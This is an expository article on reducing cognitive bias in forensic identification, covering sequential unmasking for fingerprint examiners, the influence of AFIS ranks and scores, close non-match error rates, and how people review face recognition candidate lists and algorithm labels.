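| Adam's reference print | Database | 4 | 4 | 1 | Supply after the record is locked |
| AFIS rank and score | Search software | 4 | 4 | 3 | Reveal after a recorded conclusion |
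| Adam's burglary convictions | Police file | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold |
| Adam's confession | Detective | 5 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |

Most of the numbers come from Quigley-McBride and colleagues, but the ratings for the surface and development method are illustrative. The latent print's subjectivity is 4 rather than their usual 3 because of the smudge. They would go as high as 5 for a very poor print and as low as 1 for a pristine one.

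The ratings look more precise than the evidence behind them. For example, Quigley-McBride and colleagues give a verified alibi a biasing power of 4 and cite Dror and Charlton's inconclusive experiment with six examiners. It would be safer to treat the numbers as recorded judgments than as measurements.

The worksheet also has no formula for combining the three ratings. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could withhold anything above a cut-off, but they don't specify the value. If the laboratory withheld everything with a biasing power above 3, it would withhold the reference print too, and the examiner would have nothing to compare. The laboratory therefore has to choose what to withhold permanently based on irrelevance, and biasing power is more useful for deciding how late the examiner sees the rest.

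People may still disagree about the order in which to examine evidence. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in an invented abuse case, given a video of the police interview, a transcript of it and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would have read the transcript before watching the video, and 16 would have watched the video first. Both groups left the suspect's statement until last. Some considered the video the most accurate record, and others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. Otgaar and colleagues thought LSU-E favoured starting with the video, but its criteria don't settle how biasing the video is. The order is easier to agree on in fingerprint work, because hardly anyone who accepts the method would examine the reference print before the latent one.

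### When the same examiner runs the search

Step 4 is written as if someone else ran the search. Often the examiner who marks the minutiae for AFIS also sees the results, so locking her first analysis solves only part of the problem.

An examiner who has to encode a print again after a failed search may have looked at 20 other people's fingerprints, so she can no longer analyze it without their influence. If she works alone, she could lock the first encoding before any search, save each later version separately, and treat features that appear only in a later version as changes to the original.

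A mistake in the first encoding is harder to deal with, because the software uses that encoding to choose the candidates. Suppose she mistakes a crease in the burglar's skin for a ridge ending. The search will then favour people who have a ridge ending in that position. When she compares a candidate with her locked record, the two will agree on a feature that the burglar doesn't have. So even a record made before she saw anyone's reference print can make an innocent candidate look like a better match.

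Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that another analyst submit the latent print to AFIS and randomise the candidates before passing them on, so that the ranking doesn't bias the main examiner. This arrangement has a second advantage if the main examiner also analyses the print without seeing the other analyst's encoding, because a false feature will then count as agreement only if both people mark it. That could still happen if they misread the same blur.

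This takes two people's time for every search. A laboratory that can't do this for every case could reserve it for poor prints and for cases that depend on a single latent print.

### What laboratories have tried

Jeffrey Wells, a biologist at West Virginia University, accepted the reasoning of Krane and colleagues but objected that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis. He wrote that if laboratories adopted sequential unmasking, they would not know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune to a common human tendency, and that scientists in most fields already use blind procedures when they interpret data subjectively.

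Krane and colleagues also cited studies of bias among fingerprint examiners, hair examiners and forensic psychologists. Brent Ostrum checked these and found that several had tested only students. One study of 180 mental health experts had found no statistically significant bias. Ostrum was right that this was weak evidence about working examiners. But Krane and colleagues still had a reasonable case for trying the procedure, since changing the order of work does much less harm than a wrongful conviction. Their argument doesn't show how much benefit a laboratory should expect.

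No published trial appears to compare fingerprint examiners' error rates with and without linear sequential unmasking (LSU). The FBI adopted a similar order of work after the Mayfield case, but it changed several other rules as well, so the effect of the new order can't be isolated from its later record. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories used LSU but that few had published accounts of how they did it. The three accounts they cite concern insects, firearms and bloodstain patterns. CSAFE reported that, when the researchers released their worksheet, they were still looking for laboratories to take part in its initial testing.

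Recording the evidence first is more likely to keep the candidate from influencing the initial analysis than to make the conclusion more accurate. An examiner can't adjust her first reading to fit a print she hasn't seen. But she can still explain away a difference once she starts comparing the prints, and the locked record only makes it easier for someone else to notice.

A trial that counted wrong conclusions would have to be large. Suppose examiners falsely identify 1% of close non-matches under the old procedure and LSU halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 non-mated comparisons under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A trial that counted how often examiners revise features to fit a close non-match would need far fewer comparisons, but a drop in revisions would not prove that errors had fallen.

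Quigley-McBride and colleagues give no figures for how long LSU takes. In database work, most of the added time probably goes to searches that lead nowhere. If full documentation added 15 minutes to each latent print and one search in ten produced a promising candidate, the laboratory would spend an extra 150 minutes per promising candidate. The Inspector General's looser rule for database searches would reduce that to 15 minutes, but the examiner would see the candidate's print before fully documenting the latent print.

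The procedure might affect trials even if it doesn't affect accuracy. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures to reduce bias. They see this as a benefit, but it is only a benefit if the procedures work.

### The 2025 dispute over sequencing

The most direct experiment on the order of information is reported in *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) and concerns predictions of reoffending. The researchers gave 308 people, most with no experience of such work, an invented case of a man convicted of rape. Participants scored his risk on a standard scale based on his age and criminal record, and learned that the correct score meant a below-average risk. Then they said whether their own assessment was higher, lower or the same.

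Some participants also read details that were irrelevant to the scale but made the man seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. One group read them before using the scale, and another read them after using it but before giving their own assessment.

| Irrelevant details | Participants | Departed from the scale's result | Departed, among those who used the scale correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
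| Never | 106 | 48% | 41% |
| Before using the scale | 99 | 76% | 82% |
| After using the scale | 103 | 72% | 76% |

Nearly all the departures were upwards. The irrelevant details clearly influenced people, and delaying them made little difference. Oberlader and Verschuere calculated that the results were about 7.5 times more likely if sequencing had no effect than if it helped. Among participants who had used the scale correctly, that figure fell to 2.75, which is weak evidence either way.

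Sequencing could also still have a moderate benefit. The irrelevant details shifted assessments by an estimated 0.40 standard deviations, and the 95% interval for the benefit of sequencing extended to 0.29. However, the average departure was slightly larger in the group that received the details late.

Kukucka, who helped develop LSU-E, and Quigley-McBride, who led the work on the worksheet, published a critical commentary. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) answered three of their objections in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*.

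The most important objection was that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant information altogether, not supply it later. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that this is often impractical in psychological assessments, because experts have little guidance about what is relevant and, in Germany, must by law assess each case individually. They acknowledged that relevance is much clearer for fingerprints. The objection is therefore stronger for a fingerprint laboratory, which can permanently withhold a confession from its examiners.

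Kukucka and Quigley-McBride also objected that participants learned the correct risk score, which no real expert would. Oberlader and Verschuere said they wanted everyone to start from the same baseline. But giving participants the score removed one of the main ways sequencing might have helped. If early exposure to the irrelevant details had distorted someone's scoring, the feedback would have corrected it before the final assessment.

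The third objection was that the experiment could not show how people's thinking changed as they received information. Oberlader and Verschuere agreed and suggested asking participants in future studies to think aloud.

A second experiment avoids part of the problem with the feedback by reporting the scores and the final judgment separately. In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. They received contextual information before scoring, after scoring or not at all. The scores were similar regardless of whether or when participants received the information, so sequencing had no bias to prevent at that stage. The final judgment showed strong bias, and delaying the information until after scoring did not prevent it.

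Neither experiment tested LSU as a fingerprint examiner would use it, since both delayed irrelevant information, whereas LSU delays the reference print. But they do suggest that an early, unbiased record won't keep biasing information from affecting a conclusion that is still open. This is a good reason for an examiner to record her conclusion before she sees the AFIS score, and for the laboratory to report that conclusion even if she later changes her mind.

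### Whether the first record becomes an anchor

Committing to an early reading could create a bias of its own. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Those who first said "innocent" tended to acquit, and those who first said "guilty" were more likely to convict. Otgaar and colleagues infer that the early verdict influenced the later one. But the same pattern could appear if the students kept the opinions they already had, so a convincing test would need a comparison group that gave no early verdict.

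Even if the effect is real, marking a latent print differs from giving a verdict. The examiner commits to a description of the ridges before she knows whose print she will compare them with. Her mistakes can favour a particular candidate if the search used the same markings, but otherwise they are more likely to count against the true source. If she confidently marks a ridge as splitting where the burglar's ridge ends, she may refuse to revise the marking when she compares it with his print, and wrongly exclude him.

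Strict limits on changes would make that kind of false exclusion more likely, and a ban would also have blocked Green's one correct revision. Blind review of changes to confident marks therefore seems better than a ban, because a second examiner who sees only the latent print can correct a mistake without knowing which candidate the correction would favour.

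## Working through a ranked list of fingerprint candidates

AFIS usually lists its candidates in order of similarity, so an examiner knows which print scored highest before she has compared any ridges. This could make her too quick to identify the first candidate and dismiss the others. The ranking also saves her a lot of time, because the right print is usually at the top if it is on the list.

### What rank and score tell an examiner

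The score depends on one pair of prints, but the rank also depends on who else is in the database. In the invented burglary, Adam ranks first because nobody else scored higher. If the police added a million people's prints, he might rank third, even though neither his print nor the latent print had changed.

Developers build these systems to find similar prints. AAAS cautions that the systems are not designed to decide whether two prints have the same source, or to measure how strongly a comparison supports that conclusion. The companies also keep their algorithms secret, so it is hard for outside scientists to judge how much weight a particular result deserves as evidence.

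The gap between the first and second candidates' scores may be more useful than either score alone. *Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) describes the FBI Laboratory's tests of the software that searches the FBI's fingerprint database. In those tests, the gap was the best indicator of whether the first candidate was the true source. When the gap was at least 1,200 points on the system's own scale, the first candidate was the true source in 99.3% of trials. That percentage depends partly on how often the true source was in the database, so a large gap would be weaker evidence in a laboratory that often searches for people who have never been fingerprinted.

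Examiners have increasingly good reason to expect the right print at the top of the list. In a NIST evaluation published in 2011, the best system put the right print first in only 66.7% of searches, according to AAAS. In July 2026, ID Tech Wire's *Innovatrics ranks first on four NIST latent fingerprint accuracy measures* reported 99.3% for the leading system. An examiner who checked only the first candidate would have missed one source in three at the older rate. At the newer rate, the right print would be lower down or missing in about one search in 140.

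Laboratories may get worse results on their own evidence. In a study summarised by CSAFE (2025), examiners found no match for 41% of the test prints although the source was in the database, almost always because the software had not returned the right candidate. But examiners could learn from this too that the right print is either first or absent. Gibb and Riemen warn that if 95% of hits are at rank one, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them.

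### Moving the right print down the list

*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on whether rank affects examiners' conclusions. The researchers gave 23 latent print examiners 3,680 candidate lists as part of their normal casework. The lists averaged 15 candidates each and required 55,200 comparisons in total. The researchers changed the position of the matching print, which should have made no difference if examiners judged only the ridges.

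The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list. In some of these cases the correct print was further down, so the examiner both identified the wrong person and missed the true source.

The result for missed matches is easier to interpret. The same print is no harder to recognise in twelfth place than in first, so if examiners treat it differently, the likely cause is how they work through the list. False identifications near the top could have the same cause, but the software puts the closest look-alikes first. Unless the researchers also shuffle the wrong candidates, examiners may make more mistakes there because those prints are more similar to the one being searched. Both explanations could be true, and they call for different remedies,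 since shuffling the list would remove the influence of rank but leave the look-alikes on it.

The number of comparisons also makes the evidence look more precise than it is. All 55,200 came from 23 examiners, and a few who habitually skimmed the end of the list could have strongly influenced the results. But the examiners saw these lists in their ordinary work, which makes the study more realistic than most experiments on forensic bias.

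The researchers manipulated the candidates' position in the list, so the study doesn't show how much a visible score would add. The closest evidence comes from Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, in which random scores swayed volunteers comparing faces.

### How often close non-matches mislead examiners

Rank would matter less if examiners could reliably reject a wrong print wherever it appeared in the list. Koehler and Liu (2020) tested this ability in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, using two pairs of very similar prints from different people. Senior examiners from 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies had five days to compare them in a mandatory online proficiency test. In each pair, the examiners saw eight points that agreed, then one that did not.

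On the first pair, 17 of 107 responses (15.9%) were false identifications, and on the second, 27 of 96 (28.1%) were. The combined rate was 21.7% (95% confidence interval 16.2% to 28.0%). Even if all 125 agencies are counted for each pair, the rates are 13.6% and 21.6%.

Examiners who made the mistake had often failed to note any important difference between the prints. A smaller number had seen differences but explained them away as unimportant, as the FBI examiners did with Mayfield's print. A rule requiring examiners to explain differences is less likely to prevent the first kind of error, because they can't explain a difference they haven't noticed.

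The test instructions discouraged examiners from answering "inconclusive", in keeping with Chinese practice, so some of those who made false identifications might otherwise have chosen that answer. But the first pair had also misled examiners in earlier research. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, report that 11 of 124 examiners wrongly identified the pair as a match in one study and 3 of 29 in another, or about 9% and 10%. Some close non-matches are evidently much less misleading. In a 2012 test they also cite, 158 experts had a false identification rate of only 2.2% on five close non-matches from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images.

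An identification is weak evidence when it comes from a pair like those in the Chinese test. Even if examiners always identified prints that really did come from the same finger, a false identification rate of 21.7% would give a likelihood ratio of at most

1 ÷ 0.217 ≈ 4.6.

Thompson's estimate for an earlier test of American examiners was about 500. A court's difficulty is that neither the examiner nor the jury knows which kind of pair they have.

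Eldridge and colleagues tried to make close non-matches (similar prints from different sources) easier to recognise. They built a library of about 5,500 latent prints from 100 donors, and police laboratories searched large databases for the closest non-matches to them. Ten experts chose areas of skin they expected to produce look-alikes, such as deltas (places where ridges from three directions meet) and groups of ridge endings pointing the same way. Examiners seldom see close non-matches in training or proficiency tests, so the library could give them practice on pairs with known answers. It is unclear whether practice would reduce their errors, and warnings about risky sections of a print could also make them miss more true matches.

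### A test with prints from the FBI's database

The main contrary evidence comes from a study by the FBI and the research organisation Noblis. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) asked whether the FBI's larger database and better software had made false identifications more common. According to the study's draft instructions, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, the database had grown from about 58 million people in 2009 to 128 million in 2021. The researchers expected the wrong candidates near the top of the lists it returned to be more similar to the latent print than before.

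Each of the 156 practising American examiners recruited was assigned 100 pairs of prints, 80 non-mated and 20 mated. The examiners gave 14,224 responses. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 of these for non-mated pairs and 2,830 for mated ones.

| Response | Mated pairs | Non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
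| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value for comparison | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The false identification rate of 0.2% is a share of all responses to non-mated pairs, including those in which the examiner reached no conclusion about the source. Leaving those out gives the share of conclusive answers that were wrong:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 69.8) ≈ 0.29%.

The rounded figures give 0.286%, and the count of 23 false identifications gives 0.288%. The lower rate measures how often examiners who receive a non-mated pair identify it, and the higher rate measures the same thing only for examiners who decide on an identification or an exclusion, so neither is more correct. The probability that a reported identification is wrong is a different measure, because it also depends on how many of the pairs are mated. In this study, about 1.3% of all identifications were false, but a different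 mixture of pairs would have produced a different figure.

A podcast episode about the study, *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study* (2025), notes that one participant made 13 of the 23 false identifications. If that person judged the usual 80 non-mated pairs, their error rate was about 16%. The other 155 examiners made ten false identifications, a rate of about 0.09%. The average of 0.2% therefore describes almost none of the examiners, and a defendant would want to know whether the examiner in their case was unusually error-prone.

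Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common since the earlier study, which had a rate of 0.1% according to Gibb and Riemen. The new rate is higher, but one unusual participant could easily account for the difference. Both studies recorded so few errors that a moderate rise could also have gone undetected.

No two examiners made the same false identification, whereas 15% of false exclusions were repeated by another examiner. This helps explain why the results differ so much from Koehler and Liu's. On average, about 75 examiners judged each non-mated pair. If one of those pairs had been as misleading as the easier of the two in the Chinese test, about 12 examiners would have falsely identified it. The FBI's searches apparently produced no look-alike that misleading for this study.

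Such pairs may therefore be rare but could still matter. If one pair in 50 were that misleading, a random sample of 151 non-mated pairs, the number in this study, would have about a 5% chance of containing none. The FBI runs far more searches than that. Koehler and Liu's figures are best read as the risk once an examiner meets a very close non-match, and Hicklin and colleagues' figures as the average risk over a broader set of search results.

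The average is also a rate per comparison, and an examiner working through a list makes many comparisons. If each of 20 wrong candidates carried a 0.2% risk of false identification, the chance of at least one false identification per search would be about 4% before verification. The real figure should be lower, because candidates near the bottom of a list are usually less similar and easier to reject.

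The study can't show whether rank and score bias examiners, because its design removed both. Under the draft instructions, examiners were to see one pair at a time and submit an answer before moving on. They were to be given the finger, the surface and the development method, but no rank or score. They therefore had no list to skim and no reason to treat one candidate as the software's best match. Four out of five pairs were non-mated, so they also had little reason to expect a match, unlike an examiner who has just opened a search result from very accurate software.

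Hicklin and colleagues suggest that measures to reduce the risk from these searches may be working in the agencies that use them. That could be true if the measures have made examiners more cautious, but an agency's verification rules could not have corrected anyone's answers in the study. The results fit equally well with the idea that examiners do well when they don't see the rank and score. The study had no second group who did see them, so it can't show which explanation is right.

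### What to show the examiner

The simplest policy is to show the examiner everything, including ranks and scores, which costs nothing to introduce. The examiner can start with the most likely candidate and treat a large score gap as a reason to look harder before excluding one. But the 2012 study found that a candidate's position in the list affects conclusions, and an examiner can't easily use rank to decide where to look first and then ignore it when comparing the prints.

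Hiding only the score is almost as easy. It removes a number that looks more exact than it is and keeps the examiner from seeing how far the first candidate is ahead. But the examiner can still tell from the order which candidate scored highest, and order is the one cue that researchers have tested on examiners in casework.

The Dutch national police are considering a strategy that removes the score and shuffles the list. Their examiners already work without the candidate's name and must finish analysing the latent print before they see a reference print. Gibb and Riemen, who describe the proposal, say more research is needed to support it and to show how it would affect examiners and their work. Riemen manages the Dutch system and so has a practical interest in the idea succeeding.

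Shuffling the list slows the examiner because she can no longer expect to find the match straight away. Suppose each search returns 20 candidates and she stops when she makes an identification. Suppose also that when the right print is on the list, the software puts it first 95% of the time and otherwise in one of the other 19 places at random. She then needs an average of 1.5 comparisons to find it on a ranked list and 10.5 on a shuffled one. If it is not on the list, she makes 20 comparisons either way.

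| Searches with the right print on the list | Comparisons, ranked | Comparisons, shuffled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 1,445 | 1,715 | 19% |
| 70 of 100 | 705 | 1,335 | 89% |

The extra work is therefore smallest in laboratories where most searches fail. There would be none if examiners always compared every candidate before reaching a conclusion, and there would be more if they now give up on a ranked list after the first few candidates.

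Shuffling could also cause more missed matches, a risk often left out of discussions of bias. A ranked list puts most matching prints at the top, where examiners pay the most attention. Suppose, using invented figures, that an examiner misses 2% of matching prints in first place and 10% in any other place. If 95% of them are in first place, she misses 2.4% overall. If shuffling led her to give every candidate the same attention, but she then missed 4% wherever the print appeared, she would be less biased but miss more matches. So even if rank affects misses, shuffling won't necessarily reduce them. In Hicklin and colleagues' study, false exclusions were far more common than false identifications even without a list, so a laboratory has to take this risk seriously.

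A less drastic rule would keep the ranking but require examiners to compare every candidate before declaring an identification. This would address the finding that examiners sometimes identified the wrong person when the right print was further down the list, because they would at least see the better match. It wouldn't help when the true source is not in the database. In the Mayfield case, Green stopped at the fourth candidate, but finishing the list would have helped Mayfield only if it had included Daoud's print, or if another close resemblance had made Green doubt the match to Mayfield.

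If the score is revealed only after the examiner has recorded her conclusion, it keeps some of its value but can't influence that conclusion. Tom and colleagues suggest that the score gap could support additional quality checks. For example, if she excludes the first candidate but the gap is very large, a colleague could check whether she missed a match. Using a high score to settle doubts about an identification is more dangerous, because a close non-match would also score highly.

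Tom and colleagues report that the FBI Laboratory compares fewer candidates per search now that the software is more accurate. A shorter list saves time and removes some opportunities for error, but the candidates it drops are mostly the least similar ones. The most dangerous look-alike is likely to be near the top, where any reasonable cut-off would leave it on the list. A cut-off also excludes every true source ranked below it. Gibb and Riemen calculate that, over 10,000 latent prints a year, a system that is three percentage points less accurate would fail to find 300 more people. They are discussing the choice of software, but a cut-off that lost 3% of the right prints would have the same effect.

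A short list also makes rank harder to hide. An examiner who receives a single candidate knows that it came first, even if the laboratory hides its rank. A reasonable compromise might be to show her the top five in random order, without scores, and to supply the next 15 only if she identifies nobody. She would need three comparisons on average to find the right print on a list of five, instead of more than ten on a list of 20. She would know that the second batch had scored lower, so the laboratory would have to watch for careless work on it.

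Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing these arrangements in casework. Researchers in the 2012 study slipped altered lists into normal work, so such a trial is feasible. It would need some lists that include the true source and others that contain only close non-matches. Examiners would be randomly assigned to see the lists ranked or shuffled, and with or without scores. The trial should also record how long each search takes and how many true sources examiners miss, since a laboratory could reduce false identifications simply by making examiners more reluctant to identify anyone.

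## Reviewing the candidates from a face recognition search

A face search also ends with a person looking through a list of candidates, but that person has often had much less training than a fingerprint examiner. Matching two photographs of a stranger is much harder than recognising someone we know, and people make many mistakes even when nothing pushes them towards a particular candidate. The task looks easier than it is because most of us can recognise a friend in a bad photograph.

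### How people do without any bias

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people the kind of candidate list that Australian passport officers use to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. Software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight most like the applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched.

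| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "nobody" every time would have been correct on 50% of the lists, slightly more often than the students or the review staff were, though it would never have identified anyone. The passport officers who used this software made about 60 such checks a day, and those who had worked there longer were no more accurate.

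The specialists picked the wrong face less often than the others, though they were just as likely to overlook the applicant. Picking fewer wrong faces is the more useful improvement for the police, since a wrong choice could lead them to an innocent person. But there were only seven specialists, and the study can't show whether training made them better or whether people with a talent for faces had ended up in the job.

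Passport photographs are clearer than most images from security cameras. But the two photographs of each adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average, and a police reviewer may have more than 18 seconds. The results are better evidence that the task is hard than of how often reviewers make errors in criminal investigations.

Police lists can also be much longer than eight faces. In the Detroit search that preceded the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, two algorithms returned 243 candidates each. Stewart and Kukucka cite *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) as showing that longer lists reduce reviewers' accuracy.

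Image quality also makes a large difference. In *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025), 100 untrained people compared 320 pairs of photographs, each with one clear and one low-resolution image. The researchers measured resolution by the number of pixels between the pupils. They chose pairs that a face recognition algorithm's scores suggested would be difficult, and also ran the algorithm on them.

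| Pixels between pupils | People correct | People's certainty | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The certainty score counts a firm yes or no as 100%, "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. Between 30 and 10 pixels, people's accuracy fell by more than 15 percentage points but their certainty fell by only about two, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether an image is good enough to use. Accuracy at five pixels looks worse than guessing partly because "unsure" seems to have counted as a wrong answer.

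### Why better software can make review harder

As a face recognition algorithm improves, it makes fewer mistakes that anyone can spot, and the false matches that remain are mostly people who look alike. A larger gallery has a similar effect because it contains more look-alikes. White and colleagues suspected that this was why their participants chose so many wrong faces from lists that didn't include the applicant.

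Edakoth and colleagues measured how well people catch an algorithm's false matches, using 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial algorithms. They sorted pairs of face images of different people (non-mated pairs) into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair would pass. The lowest band held pairs that would pass at a false match rate of one in 1,000 but not one in 10,000, and the highest held pairs that would pass at one in 100,000 but not one in a million. Each volunteer judged nine non-mated pairs and three pairs of the same person (mated pairs) from one algorithm, without seeing the algorithm's verdict.

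The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the non-mated pairs in the lowest band and 21% in the highest. The paper's other statistics imply about 10% for the middle band. On these figures, the rate of false acceptances more than doubled from the lowest band to the highest and detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, although the discussion describes detection as falling by more than half. The volunteers also failed to recognise a third of the mated pairs.

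This is not a good reason to loosen the threshold. Suppose the software searches photographs of a million innocent people. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it would return about 1,000 of them, and reviewers with these error rates would wrongly accept about 90. At one in 100,000, it would return about ten, and reviewers would wrongly accept about two. The stricter setting is much safer overall, although human review does less to protect the few innocent people the software still returns.

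The algorithms also differed in how easily people caught their mistakes. Going by the paper's statistics, volunteers wrongly accepted about 17% of the highest-band pairs from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the fourth. All four had similar technical accuracy, so Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should also consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors.

That seems sensible, but the evidence for ranking these particular algorithms is weaker than you might expect from a study with 801 volunteers. Each algorithm contributed only three non-mated pairs to the highest band, so one unusually convincing pair could have made an algorithm look bad. About 200 people judged each set, which gives a precise estimate for those faces but much less information about the algorithm's other errors.

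The researchers used clear, front-facing photographs and a fairly small gallery of about 2,000 people. They also removed comparisons of twins. They expect people to do worse with operational images and larger galleries. Trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers.

### When people see an answer first

Reviewers in real systems often see what the software concluded. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested the effect of this by putting a label beside each of 210 pairs of faces. The label was correct for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. One group of 30 students was told to ignore the labels, and another 30 were told to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

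| Instruction | Faces shown | Accuracy with correct label | Accuracy with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 61% |
| Check carefully | Same person | 85% | 66% |
| Check carefully | Different people | 70% | 48% |

The labels still influenced people who were told to ignore them. The instruction may have reduced that influence, but the difference between the two groups on wrongly labelled pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

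In a third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann encouraged trust in the labels by giving feedback on the first 70 pairs and showing no wrong labels until the last 70. In that final block, wrong labels reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points for pairs of the same person and by 39 for pairs of different people. The second figure is very uncertain because each of the 30 students saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that block. Still, the result is a reason to worry about software that is nearly always right.

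Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how labels change people's decisions about whether two faces match. They recruited 376 volunteers and excluded 33 who made mistakes on pictures of celebrities. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw no labels, while others saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people" and read that the label came from either a computer or a human. Each pair was labeled "same" for half of this second group and "different" for the other half.

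When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of pairs labeled "same", 17% of pairs labeled "different" and 19% of unlabeled pairs. When the faces belonged to the same person, volunteers correctly accepted 72%, 66% and 70%, respectively. The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before accepting a match, but had no detectable effect on how well they could tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

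The likelihood ratio of an accepted match was about 3.9 after a "different" label and 2.9 after a "same" label, which is the threshold shift in Thompson's model of fingerprint decisions. A reviewer's agreement is therefore weaker evidence when the software has already declared a match.

Labels from a person and labels from a computer swayed the volunteers almost equally, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than a computer's (8%). Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a tendency to follow any earlier answer.

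*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* tested the effect of a human's supposed verdict. The 195 participants watched 36 short clips in the style of security camera footage. After each clip, they read that a super-recogniser, someone with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, had matched the person to the next photograph, had not matched them, or had not seen it. They then gave their own answer.

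| Supposed verdict | Correct when the photograph showed the same person | Correct when it showed someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 84% | 76% |
| No verdict | 82% | 79% |
| Not a match | 76% | 83% |

People were significantly more likely to miss the right person when they were given a false "not a match" than when they were given no verdict. A false "match" also reduced accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount. This experiment is therefore better evidence that a colleague's opinion can cause missed matches than that it can incriminate an innocent person.

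The researchers concluded that being good at recognising faces does not protect people from this bias. Their evidence is weak because scores on the face memory test did not predict overall accuracy in the experiment, and only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser. Participants also had to remember a face from a clip, whereas a police reviewer can usually look at both images together.

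Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, used an algorithm's real output instead of invented labels. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people. For each pair, they answered, saw the algorithm's result and answered again. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and a later group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

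The algorithm was right about every pair, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Its help improved both groups' accuracy by similar amounts. Participants could have got every pair right by copying its answers, but none did. People evidently reject good advice from face recognition software as well as accepting bad advice.

The group that saw only verdicts became more inclined to say "match", even in their first answers. The group that saw scores shifted less, and they changed their confidence less when a score was close to the algorithm's threshold. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing a score instead of a verdict. But the algorithm made no mistakes in this experiment, so the results can't show how people would respond to a high score for the wrong person. Nine out of ten pairs also showed the same person, as might happen at a passport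 gate, whereas almost everyone on a candidate list is the wrong person.

### Random scores and a criminal record

Stewart and Kukucka ran an experiment closer to a police search, using randomly assigned scores and biographical details. They took images of two suspects from real surveillance footage and found three similar-looking, presumably innocent people for each. The 149 American adults in the final sample, recruited online, compared each suspect with the three candidates and could answer "none of them". One search showed scores of 98, 90 and 84, and the other showed the biographical details.

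| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating, out of 7 | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people but had no detectable effect on whom they identified. The percentages cover only the 110 people who picked someone in that search. With so few, the true share for the top score could plausibly be from about 26% to 43%, so a moderate effect is still possible. All three scores were also high, and a layperson might think that 84 out of 100 was already a good match.

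Even the effect on similarity ratings has another possible explanation. The researchers shuffled the faces but always showed the scores in the same order, 98, 90 and then 84, so people may have rated the first face higher because of its position rather than its score. A ranked list in a real system would also combine the two influences, but this experiment can't show whether hiding the scores would help if the order stayed the same.

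The criminal record had the opposite pattern, with a small effect on similarity ratings and a large one on identifications. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 43 chose the man with the record, 19 chose the man who had served in the military, and 22 chose the man who couldn't have committed the crime because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed that he had been in prison but not when.

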